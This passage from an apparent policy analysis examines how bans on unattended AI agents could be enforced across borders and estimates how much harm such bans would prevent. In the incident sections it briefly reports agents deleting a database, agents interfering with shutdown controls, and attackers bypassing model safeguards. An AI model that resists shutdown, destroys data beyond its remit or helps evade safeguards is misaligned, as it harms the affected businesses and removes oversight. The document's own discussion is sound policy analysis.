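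Pattison and colleagues also want websites to disclose which agents they block and why. An owner whose agent can't complete an order may not know whether the agent failed or the wholesaler blocked it. Disclosure would also help a regulator find sites that use security as an excuse to exclude competitors. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the FTC might already be able to treat secret blocking as deceptive, but they doubt that the agency could create a general right of access on its own.

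### How these gates compare with brokers

| Condition that helped with trading | Card payments | Logins and websites |
|---|---|---|
| There are few gates | Partly, since there are few large networks but many issuers | No, though some login services cover many sites |
| Licensed gatekeepers run them | Yes, for banks | Generally no, except in fields such as banking |
| The gatekeeper can measure the conduct | It can measure amounts and times, but not attention | It can check a declared agent's limits, but may mistake an undeclared agent for a person |
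| The gatekeeper can stop it at once | Yes, the issuer can decline a payment | Yes, the site can refuse a request |
| There is no useful market outside | No, since stablecoins exist and many harms need no payment | No for the open web, but largely yes for a particular bank or payroll account |

Card payments are most like share trading, mainly because a bank can decline a large payment before the money moves. A practical rule would require a firm to give each unattended agent its own card or credential with a low limit, and make it an offence to give the agent the firm's ordinary one. The bank would only have to enforce the limit. If the firm also had to list its agents, an inspector could look for overnight purchases on its ordinary cards. A person at home could still give an agent an ordinary card with little chance of detection.

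For logins, the rule would work best where one organisation controls access to something valuable. A payroll company can insist on a separate credential because nobody can change its customers' payroll records anywhere else. Someone whose agent only reads public websites could move to another site.

Open weights matter less for payment and identity services than they do for developers and hosts. A bank that limits a card to $200 will decline a $400 order whether the agent uses Claude or a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. Open weights matter more when a service relies on agents to identify themselves. A developer can make its own shopping agent sign every request, but an owner who runs a downloaded model in a homemade scaffold can choose not to sign.

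## When operators, hosts or models are abroad

The regulator can make a bank limit the shop's card to $200 because the bank needs a licence from the country that passed the ban. But the owner, the server or the model's developer may be in another country, where the regulator can't send an inspector or easily collect a fine. Whether the regulator can still stop the agent depends on which of these is abroad.

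### Four cross-border cases

Suppose the ban forbids unattended agents to spend more than $200 at a time, and an agent breaks it in one of these ways:

- The owner moves. They register the business in a neighbouring country, run the agent from there, and go on selling to customers at home.
- Only the server moves. The owner still works in the shop but rents a small server from a foreign host.
- The model comes from abroad. The agent runs in the back room on weights that a foreign developer published.
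- Only the victim is at home. A stranger abroad runs an agent that breaks into a local wholesaler's system and spends the wholesaler's money.

| What is abroad | Whom a court can serve at home | What it could order | Who is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Any local branch, warehouse or payment service | Stop trading with the owner, or freeze the shop's money | The owner |
| The server | The owner | Switch the agent off and produce its log | The host |
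| The model's developer | The owner | Stop running the agent unattended | The developer |
| The operator | Any domestic developer, host or payment service the operator uses | Close the operator's account | The operator |

A ban is easier to apply than it looks when only the host or the model is abroad. If it binds deployers, it still applies to a shop owner in the country, wherever the server is. The foreign host may refuse to give an inspector the log, but the owner must still keep records. It matters even less if the model comes from abroad, because a domestic developer couldn't switch off a downloaded model either.

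In the other two cases, the person responsible has left the country or was never in it. A legislature then has to claim authority over conduct abroad and find a way to enforce it.

### The reach of the EU AI Act

As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU.

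If the delivery company moved its head office and its agent out of the EU but kept suspending couriers in Lisbon, it would therefore still have a deployer's duties once the high-risk rules apply. The shop's owner would have fewer duties to avoid by moving, since a restocking agent probably isn't high-risk.

It isn't always clear when output is "used" in the EU. The Act's introductory recitals refer to output *intended* for use there. A foreign shop whose agent writes to every charger supplier it can find, including one in Lyon, could say that it never intended the agent's output for use in the EU.

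Regulators can claim authority over a foreign company more easily than they can collect a fine from it. The GDPR also covers some companies with no office in the EU, and regulators have used it against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition service from photos on the web. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €95 million in total. This includes €5.2 million France added because Clearview hadn't shown that it had obeyed an earlier order. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

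The AI Act reduces this problem for some companies by making foreign providers of high-risk systems appoint a representative in the EU. Foreign deployers, including owners who run agents, don't have to appoint one. Foreign developers that publish general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence are also exempt, unless a model presents systemic risk.

A regulator can also shut a foreign company out of its market. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. By the end of the month, the authority had ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on their own computers.

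### A foreign developer's American representative

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would require a foreign developer to appoint a US resident to accept summonses and other legal papers on its behalf before making an AI system available in the United States. The bill calls this person an "agent", a term unrelated here to AI agents.

The developer would give the Attorney General the representative's name, address and written acceptance, and report any change within 15 days. The names would appear in a public registry. A developer that appointed no representative could not deploy any AI system in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an order to stop it.

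For a company that sells access to a model, appointing a representative costs much less than losing American customers would. The rule is much weaker against someone who only publishes weights. The bill doesn't define "deploy", but it defines a deployer as a person who "uses or operates" a system. A developer in Beijing that posts weights online could argue that it does neither in the United States.

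The bill might also cover too much. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and its definition of a system is broad enough to include many scaffolds. A volunteer in Berlin might have to find a representative in America before giving away a scaffold that is just a 60-line loop.

A different section could do more about foreign models. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. Suppose a design fault in a foreign model leads the shop's agent to do $40,000 of damage to a wholesaler's records. The wholesaler could sue the shop's owner for the developer's share, and the owner would then have to seek reimbursement from the foreign developer. If the developer were in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the claim against an owner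 who asked for dismissal and hadn't altered or deliberately misused the model.

This would make foreign weights more expensive for anyone with assets to lose, and a careful business might choose a supplier it can sue. But the bill imposes liability for harm, so an owner who leaves a harmless agent running all night would owe nothing. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025 and, like the other pending bills, will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it.

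### Getting evidence from another country

When a stranger's agent breaks into the wholesaler's system, the police may have only the address of a server in another country. The usual way to learn who rented it is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence, often under a treaty. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In that time, an agent on OpenClaw's default schedule would wake about 14,400 times, and the host might delete its records long before the request was answered.

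Governments also often refuse to search premises or seize data for a foreign investigator unless the conduct is a crime in their own country too. Most countries punish breaking into computers, but running an agent without watching it would be a crime only where the legislature had passed a similar ban. An investigator could therefore expect help with the break-in, but probably not with a shop that had moved abroad and let its agent buy chargers without approval.

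The EU has a faster procedure for its own members. Under its e-evidence regulation, which was due to apply from August 2026, authorities in most member states can order a company that offers services in the EU to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, even if it stores the data elsewhere. The procedure is only for criminal cases, so authorities couldn't use it to enforce a ban backed only by administrative fines. To get the contents of a customer's files, they must generally be investigating an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for some crimes such as hacking.

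An operator with a business to protect may cooperate without any of this. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal. Only the victim was in Australia, but OpenAI is a known company with customers around the world, which gives it a reason to cooperate. A fraudster who rents a server under a false name has no such reason.

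### The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos

Export controls can't stop a foreign agent from arriving, but they could help in the fourth case if the operator abroad depends on a domestic model. The US government tried to control access to two models by nationality in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's foreign employees.

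The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company had disabled both models by the next day.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department adopted a more practical way to sort users and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Its letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also exempted those organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to check each user's nationality. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day, 19 days after the order.

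The order withdrew a closed model worldwide with one letter to one company, but it failed to separate foreigners from Americans. With several months' notice, a developer could collect identity documents, but agents would still complicate the check. An agent has no nationality, and the account it uses may belong to an American firm while the employee who started it is French. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the controls could also apply to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the models.

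The order may not have denied attackers much either. It followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic says it found the same flaws with less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but if the results are right, a foreign attacker who lost Fable could have done the same work with another model. Anthropic also added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter interrupts harmless coding requests more often.

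The order's legal basis is doubtful. The Commerce Department controls exports, but someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, never the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with the department's older position on cloud computing, and adds that in 2016 the department said potential access to technology doesn't amount to receiving it.

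The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers (distillation). According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country exclude compiled programs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals.

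A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). A legislature that wants this power over agents would do better to put it in a statute, with notice and a right of appeal, than to rely on a letter about exports.

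### Whether a ban moves the activity abroad

Critics of national bans argue that the banned activity just moves abroad. During the Fable freeze, investors warned that Chinese open-source rivals were gaining time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*. The freeze lasted 19 days, which is too short to test that prediction. Since no major economy has banned unattended agents, better evidence comes from other kinds of computing that people can do almost anywhere.

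China banned bitcoin mining in 2021. Miners run computers that compete to perform calculations and earn bitcoin for it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the world's mining power:

| | Before the ban | Summer 2021 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44% (May) | 0% (July) | 22% |
| United States | 17% (April) | 35% (August) | Not used here |

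Much of the mining did move, most visibly to the United States. But China's share soon recovered to half its earlier level. The centre thought that many miners had probably never left and had hidden behind foreign internet addresses. Its figures depend on miners' internet addresses, so its figure of zero for July was almost certainly too low.

Mining takes racks of machines and a lot of electricity, so it is much easier to find than a scaffold on a laptop. If so many miners could stay and hide, the shop's owner has little reason to emigrate. A ban on agents may lead small operators to hide more of their activity than they move abroad.

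Large firms behave differently because they want customers in rich markets. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, left China in 2017 after the government banned such exchanges, and later claimed to have no headquarters. In 2019 it said it would stop serving Americans on its main platform. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, alleged that about 16% of Binance's accounts in August 2020 still belonged to customers Binance had identified as being in the United States. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to federal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion and leave the American market completely. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

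Binance moved its business but remained subject to American law because it still wanted American customers. A foreign company that sells shopping agents to Americans would be in the same position. Threatening to exclude someone from the American market wouldn't work against a person who writes fraudulent messages from abroad, because they have no legitimate business there to lose.

Some scholars go further and argue that a large market can set terms for everyone, which Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the Brussels effect. Companies that can't afford to give up European customers follow EU rules, and they follow them everywhere if separate versions of a product would cost too much. The Fable order had a similar effect for 19 days, when Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans and had to treat them alike.

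But rules on unattended agents don't fit the theory well, because approval is a setting. A scaffold's maker could turn approvals on for users in Paris and leave them off in Dallas with a few lines of code. A rule on how developers train or test a model should have more effect abroad, since training a separate model for each market is expensive.

Even then, a developer may prefer to withhold the product. In 2024 Meta excluded individuals and companies based in the EU from the licence for the image-reading versions of its open model Llama 3.2. It had earlier blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for a similar decision. Europeans could break the licence by downloading a copy from somebody else, so law-abiding businesses were most likely to go without the models.

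Each side of this dispute seems right about only some operators. Regulators of a big market can probably impose their terms on companies that sell agents there, at least for customers in that market. They have much less influence over people who can run an agent with just a computer and a downloaded model.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Two countries could close some of these gaps by agreeing on common rules. China and the United States took a small step in September 2026, when they agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue. The two sides had already held a first session and planned another before the end of November. It isn't clear whether the second formal session took place,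 although Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The meeting produced an understanding about autonomy, but only in war. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi more broadly urged both countries to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. None of these statements restricts a shop that leaves its agent running overnight.

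The incident channel could matter more for agents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He said each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on what counts as serious.

They would also have to decide who answers the call and what counts as an incident, which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* identifies as open questions. The article also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking how either government would convince the other that a break-in by its agents wasn't a deliberate attack. A quick, honest warning might help, but the victim's country would still have nobody to punish unless the other government was willing to investigate.

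Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Governments could agree on something much narrower, such as all making it a crime to let an agent recklessly break into other people's systems, as Hawley and Murphy propose for the United States. Investigators in different countries could then more easily ask each other for evidence, and nobody would have to prove in a foreign court that the operator had been asleep.

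## Estimating how much a ban would stop

Developers, hosts and payment services can each stop some unattended agents, but none can stop one that runs on its owner's computer and never buys anything. To estimate a ban's overall effect, a legislature has to add up what each rule stops, subtract the agents whose owners find another way to run them, and consider how much harm the rest do. Good figures for most of this don't exist yet, so the example below uses invented ones.

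### A thousand imaginary agents

Suppose a country has 1,000 unattended agents. One rule requires developers to cut off customers who run them, and another requires the same of companies that host open-weight models.

| Where the model runs | Agents | Share the rule stops | Stopped | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's servers | 700 | 80% | 560 | 140 |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
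| Open-weight model on the owner's hardware | 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 680 | 320 |

The ban's coverage, the share of unattended agents it stops, is 68%. The 80% estimate for closed models is generous, since a developer can't see whether anyone approved an order. If developers found only 40% of agents on closed models, the ban would stop 400 agents. If hosts instead found half as many agents as estimated, it would still stop 620.

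Some owners who are cut off will start supervising their agents, which is the purpose of the ban, and some will give up. Others will switch to a downloaded model on their own hardware. If a quarter of the 680 do this, 170 agents will start running again and the ban will stop only 510. Agents on private hardware, which were 10% of the total before the ban, will then be 270 of the remaining 490, or 55%, so inspectors would have a harder job than when they started.

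The figure of a quarter is a guess, and private hardware is not the easiest alternative to a closed model. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an employee who used Claude Code through a company platform that offered several models. DeepSeek's open-weight model handled about 79% of the agent's calls and Claude Opus about 17%, because the company encouraged the cheaper model. Users chose the model in the tool's settings. If leaving a closed model is that easy, many owners will probably try a hosted open-weight model before they buy hardware. If the 140 movers from closed models do this, and the host rule permanently stops 60% of them, the ban stops 594 agents.

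### Two rules with one way around both

Each agent in the table faces only one rule, but a real agent may face several. The shop's owner might run the scaffold on a rented server and call a closed model from it. If a developer rule stops 80% of such agents and a host rule stops 60%, it is tempting to combine them like this:

1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = 92%

This formula is correct only if the two rules work independently, so that an owner who escapes the developer rule is as likely as anyone else to be stopped by the host. That would make sense if escaping were a matter of luck. But an owner who escapes by running a downloaded model on a laptop has left the developer and the host at the same time. A better formula is:

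coverage = 1 − (1 − *a*) × *e*

Here *a* is the share that the developer rule stops, and *e* is the share of those who escape it who also escape the host rule. If everyone who escapes the developer rule moves to a laptop, *e* is 100% and coverage is 80%, the same as with the developer rule alone. If half move to a laptop and the host rule stops 60% of the rest, *e* is 70% and coverage is 86%.

A second rule adds the most when people can't evade it the same way they evaded the first. For example, if a shop owner gets around a ban by running the whole agent on a computer in the back room, the bank's $200 limit on the shop's card still works.

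### Weighting by harm

The estimate so far gives an agent that orders chargers the same weight as one that steals passwords. Suppose instead that the 100 agents on private hardware cause half of the expected harm, because people with something to hide prefer them, and that the other 900 share the rest evenly. The 680 agents that the rules stop before anyone moves then account for 680 ÷ 900 × 50%, or about 38% of the harm. Once a quarter of the owners have moved, that share falls to 28%.

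The result depends heavily on that one assumption:

| Share of harm from the 100 private agents | Harm prevented before anyone moves | Harm prevented after a quarter move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 51% |
| 50% | 38% | 28% |
| 90% | 8% | 6% |

The last column assumes that an agent does as much harm after moving as before. It could do more, since the developer no longer monitors it and the owner may have picked a model without safeguards. If the 170 agents that moved each became twice as harmful, the ban would prevent 19% of the harm instead of 28%. If they became more than four times as harmful, the ban would increase total harm.

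### What usage data can replace

The best public figures on where agents run come from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) analyses OpenRouter's records, which cover about 2% of the world's AI token use. It counts tokens as "agentic" if the model's response ended with a request to use a tool. The agentic share of tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

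That is an enormous change, but a legislature can't use it to work out how many agents there are. The agentic total for the first 27 days of September 2026 was 371 trillion tokens, which could come from about 950,000 copies of the busier shop agent or from 95,000 agents that were ten times busier. The measure also leaves out half-hourly checks that find nothing to do, because they end without a tool request. And it doesn't distinguish between a programmer who reads every line and one who leaves the agent running while asleep.

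For the split between closed and open-weight models, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), by three of the same economists, gives figures for one week in April 2026. Closed models processed 51.6% of OpenRouter's tokens but took 84.7% of the money. These figures cover all uses, not just agents. Still, they can replace the invented split among the 900 agents that don't run on private hardware:

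| How the 900 agents divide | On closed models | On hosted open-weight models | Stopped before anyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented split | 700 | 200 | 680 |
| By tokens | 464 | 436 | 633 |
| By spending | 762 | 138 | 692 |

This split hardly changes the ban's coverage, so a legislature needn't worry much about it. It would learn more from estimates of how many unattended agents developers can detect and how much harm comes from agents run on private hardware.

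OpenRouter's records don't cover models run on private hardware, because requests to those models don't pass through OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of the records, says they capture a representative cross-section of how people use models. That may be true of people who pay for hosted models, but not of people who download one to avoid being seen.

Even a scaffold built to run at home may depend on a closed model. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) reports on one researcher's OpenClaw agent, which used about 74 million tokens in 25 days. Nearly all of them went through OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two companies could have shut it down. One researcher's usage is little evidence about OpenClaw's other users, but estimates shouldn't assume that everyone who runs a scaffold at home also runs the model there.

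### How many agents run without a person

Developers can partly estimate how much a ban would stop among their own customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made through its API. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, leaving 27% that didn't. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, seemed irreversible.

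Anthropic sampled tool calls, not agents, so the 27% isn't the share of agents that are unattended. An agent that makes thousands of calls counts for more than one that makes ten. Anthropic also couldn't link calls into sessions or see reviews that customers carry out later, and it used Claude to classify the calls.

In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, new users used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of those using automatic approval were evidently watching. Anthropic has since changed its default settings, and the share of sessions without manual approval is probably higher now.

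Harm also appears to be very unevenly spread in Anthropic's data. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine "heartbeat" checks that a system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. A ban on unattended agents would stop a lot of activity like this, which would increase the ban's coverage but prevent almost no harm.

### Who ran the agents that caused trouble

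Incident records ought to show where the harm comes from. According to ITWeb, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 records. *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes the Orca AI Incident Archive, which had 354 records, of which 127 involved actual damage and 70 were about policy. The totals differ this much partly because the collections use different criteria for inclusion.

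None of these totals says who ran the agents. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a live dashboard, sorts incidents by AI company, agent, technique and means of entry, but not by deployer. The security company Manifold examined 59 incidents and found that only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* A legislature can at least sort some known cases by hand:

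| Who ran the agent | Incident | Model | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary business | An agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups | Closed | A limit on the agent's credentials |
| Apparently the developer | Agents made thousands of edits to DSEWiki, a German programming wiki | Apparently OpenAI's | Better isolation |
| A hostile group | Spies used Claude Code to automate most of a hacking campaign | Closed | Closing the accounts sooner |
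| Hackers | Attacks on organisations in 14 countries | Open-weight | A host, if they rented one |

The first case comes from the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The deletion caused a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, a platform for managing rentals. Someone watching the screen could hardly have reacted in nine seconds, so a rule that counted watching as supervision wouldn't have helped.

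The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* entry says the wiki's agents were apparently linked to OpenAI. This link and the breach at Hugging Face suggest that a model of the ban's coverage needs another row for agents that developers run themselves.

The spying case fits least well with the assumption that the worst operators use private hardware. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page reports that a group linked to the Chinese state allegedly bypassed Claude Code's safeguards and used the tool for espionage. If a well-resourced attacker chose a closed model, perhaps because it was better than the alternatives, a rule on developers could reach some very harmful agents. But Anthropic could identify the group only because it used Anthropic's service. A similar group using a downloaded model might never have appeared in the database, so these cases can't show whether such attackers more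 often use closed models or downloaded ones.

Orca's categories give a rough idea of motive. It tagged 51 records as agents used as weapons, such as for intrusion or fraud, and 25 as runaway agents, though one record can have several tags. MIT's *Incident overview* similarly finds that people caused about half of reported incidents on purpose, but it covers all kinds of AI. Neither source records where the models ran, so neither can replace the invented 50%.

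### Why incident counts are not rates

Kumar and colleagues compiled a registry that includes 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records where a person had to approve actions and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. A supporter of a ban could easily misuse this result, which appears to show that removing the person makes harm almost seven times as likely.

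Kumar and colleagues explain why this doesn't follow. Researchers often report a weakness before it hurts anyone, and such reports made up 23 of the 25 records with human approval but 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. When they adjusted their full catalogue for the mix of reports, the figures were 41% and 45%, with very few approval cases. They also had no count of agents that ran without incident, so they couldn't calculate a failure rate for either group. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

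Many incidents never become public. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that companies and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases, some of which are ordinary internal tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws mostly on what developers have published about their own models, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that nobody reported or noticed. Public records therefore probably overrepresent large developers that disclose their mistakes, compared with people running agents at home.

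A reporting law could improve the data if it required the right information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public reports omit useful but sensitive information, such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. For the coverage model, reports would also need to include who deployed the agent, where its model ran and whether anyone approved the harmful action.

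Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes voluntary American guidance from October 2026 that defines "control incidents" as significant actions that neither an operator nor an adversary directed. A register of incidents that used this definition would leave out thefts that a fraudster told an agent to commit, so it couldn't show how much harm a ban would fail to prevent.

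### "Cheap to do, so not worth banning"

People who doubt that a ban can work often argue roughly as follows:

1. Anyone can run an unattended agent cheaply.
2. If anyone can do something cheaply, the authorities can't stop most of the people who do it.
3. A ban that can't stop most of the conduct isn't worth having.

The first premise is true of a simple loop but less true of an agent that runs one of the largest open-weight models or has to work reliably for months.

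The second premise is based on a confusion between what something costs and how many suppliers it depends on. A trading program is cheap to write, but its orders still have to go through a broker. In the invented example, the rules stop most of the 900 agents on other people's servers, even if all of them are cheap to run. The premise seems right for the 100 agents on private hardware.

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose that stopping an agent prevents harm worth *h* to other people and costs its owner a benefit worth *g*. If the ban stops *n* agents and costs *F* to enforce, it does more good than harm when:

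*n* × (*h* − *g*) > *F*

Low coverage makes *n* smaller, which matters if enforcement is expensive. But if the average agent the ban stops does more good than harm, stopping more of them only increases the loss. Suppose all 1,000 agents together do $2 million of harm a year, half of it from the 100 on private hardware. The other 900 then do about $1,111 of harm each, on average. If each is worth $2,000 a year to its owner, the ban loses $889 a year for every agent it stops, even with free enforcement. If total harm is $5 million with the same split, the ban gains $778 a year per agent, and stopping 510 agents is worth about $397,000 a year before enforcement costs.

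Partial enforcement can be worthwhile, and counting only the agents it stops may understate its effect, because it also raises costs for people who keep running them. Someone who runs 1,000 agents to send fraudulent messages, earning $6 a day from each and paying $4.80 for its tokens, makes a profit of $1,200 a day. If the ban forces them to use a supplier that charges $2 a day more for each agent, they lose $800 a day. The same increase would have little effect on a fraudster who earns $50 a day from each agent.

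A ban could also remove much of the commercial supply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agent products and found six that could start a task when an email arrived or a database changed, and carry it out with nobody involved. Their suppliers include Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, which can't easily ignore a law. Many customers probably wouldn't build their own replacement.

A ban could affect even an owner whom no inspector visits if the owner's agent causes an accident. If the shop's agent damaged a wholesaler's records, the wholesaler could cite the breach of the ban as evidence that the owner had been careless. In many American states, breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. A lawsuit helps the wholesaler only if it can find the owner and the owner has money to pay.

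Critics can reply that each of these effects falls mainly on people who weren't causing the harm. Google's customers would lose their overnight agents, and a shop with insurance and a good reputation would worry about being sued. A fraudster who already risks prison for theft would hardly be put off by a smaller penalty for running the agent unsupervised. ITWeb quotes the technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck, who thinks guardrails for AI companies need consequences such as jail time. That could well influence executives, since prosecutors can find them, but it wouldn't do more to deter someone nobody can trace.

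This is a good objection to a total ban, because it implies that the agents a ban stops will have a low *h* and a high *g*. It is weaker against limits on what unattended agents may do. When total harm is $2 million, the total ban loses money. If a spending cap prevented 60% of each compliant agent's harm and cost its owner 10% of the benefit, it would prevent $667 of harm per agent at a cost of $200. The cap would save more than it cost even though it did nothing about the 100 agents on private hardware.
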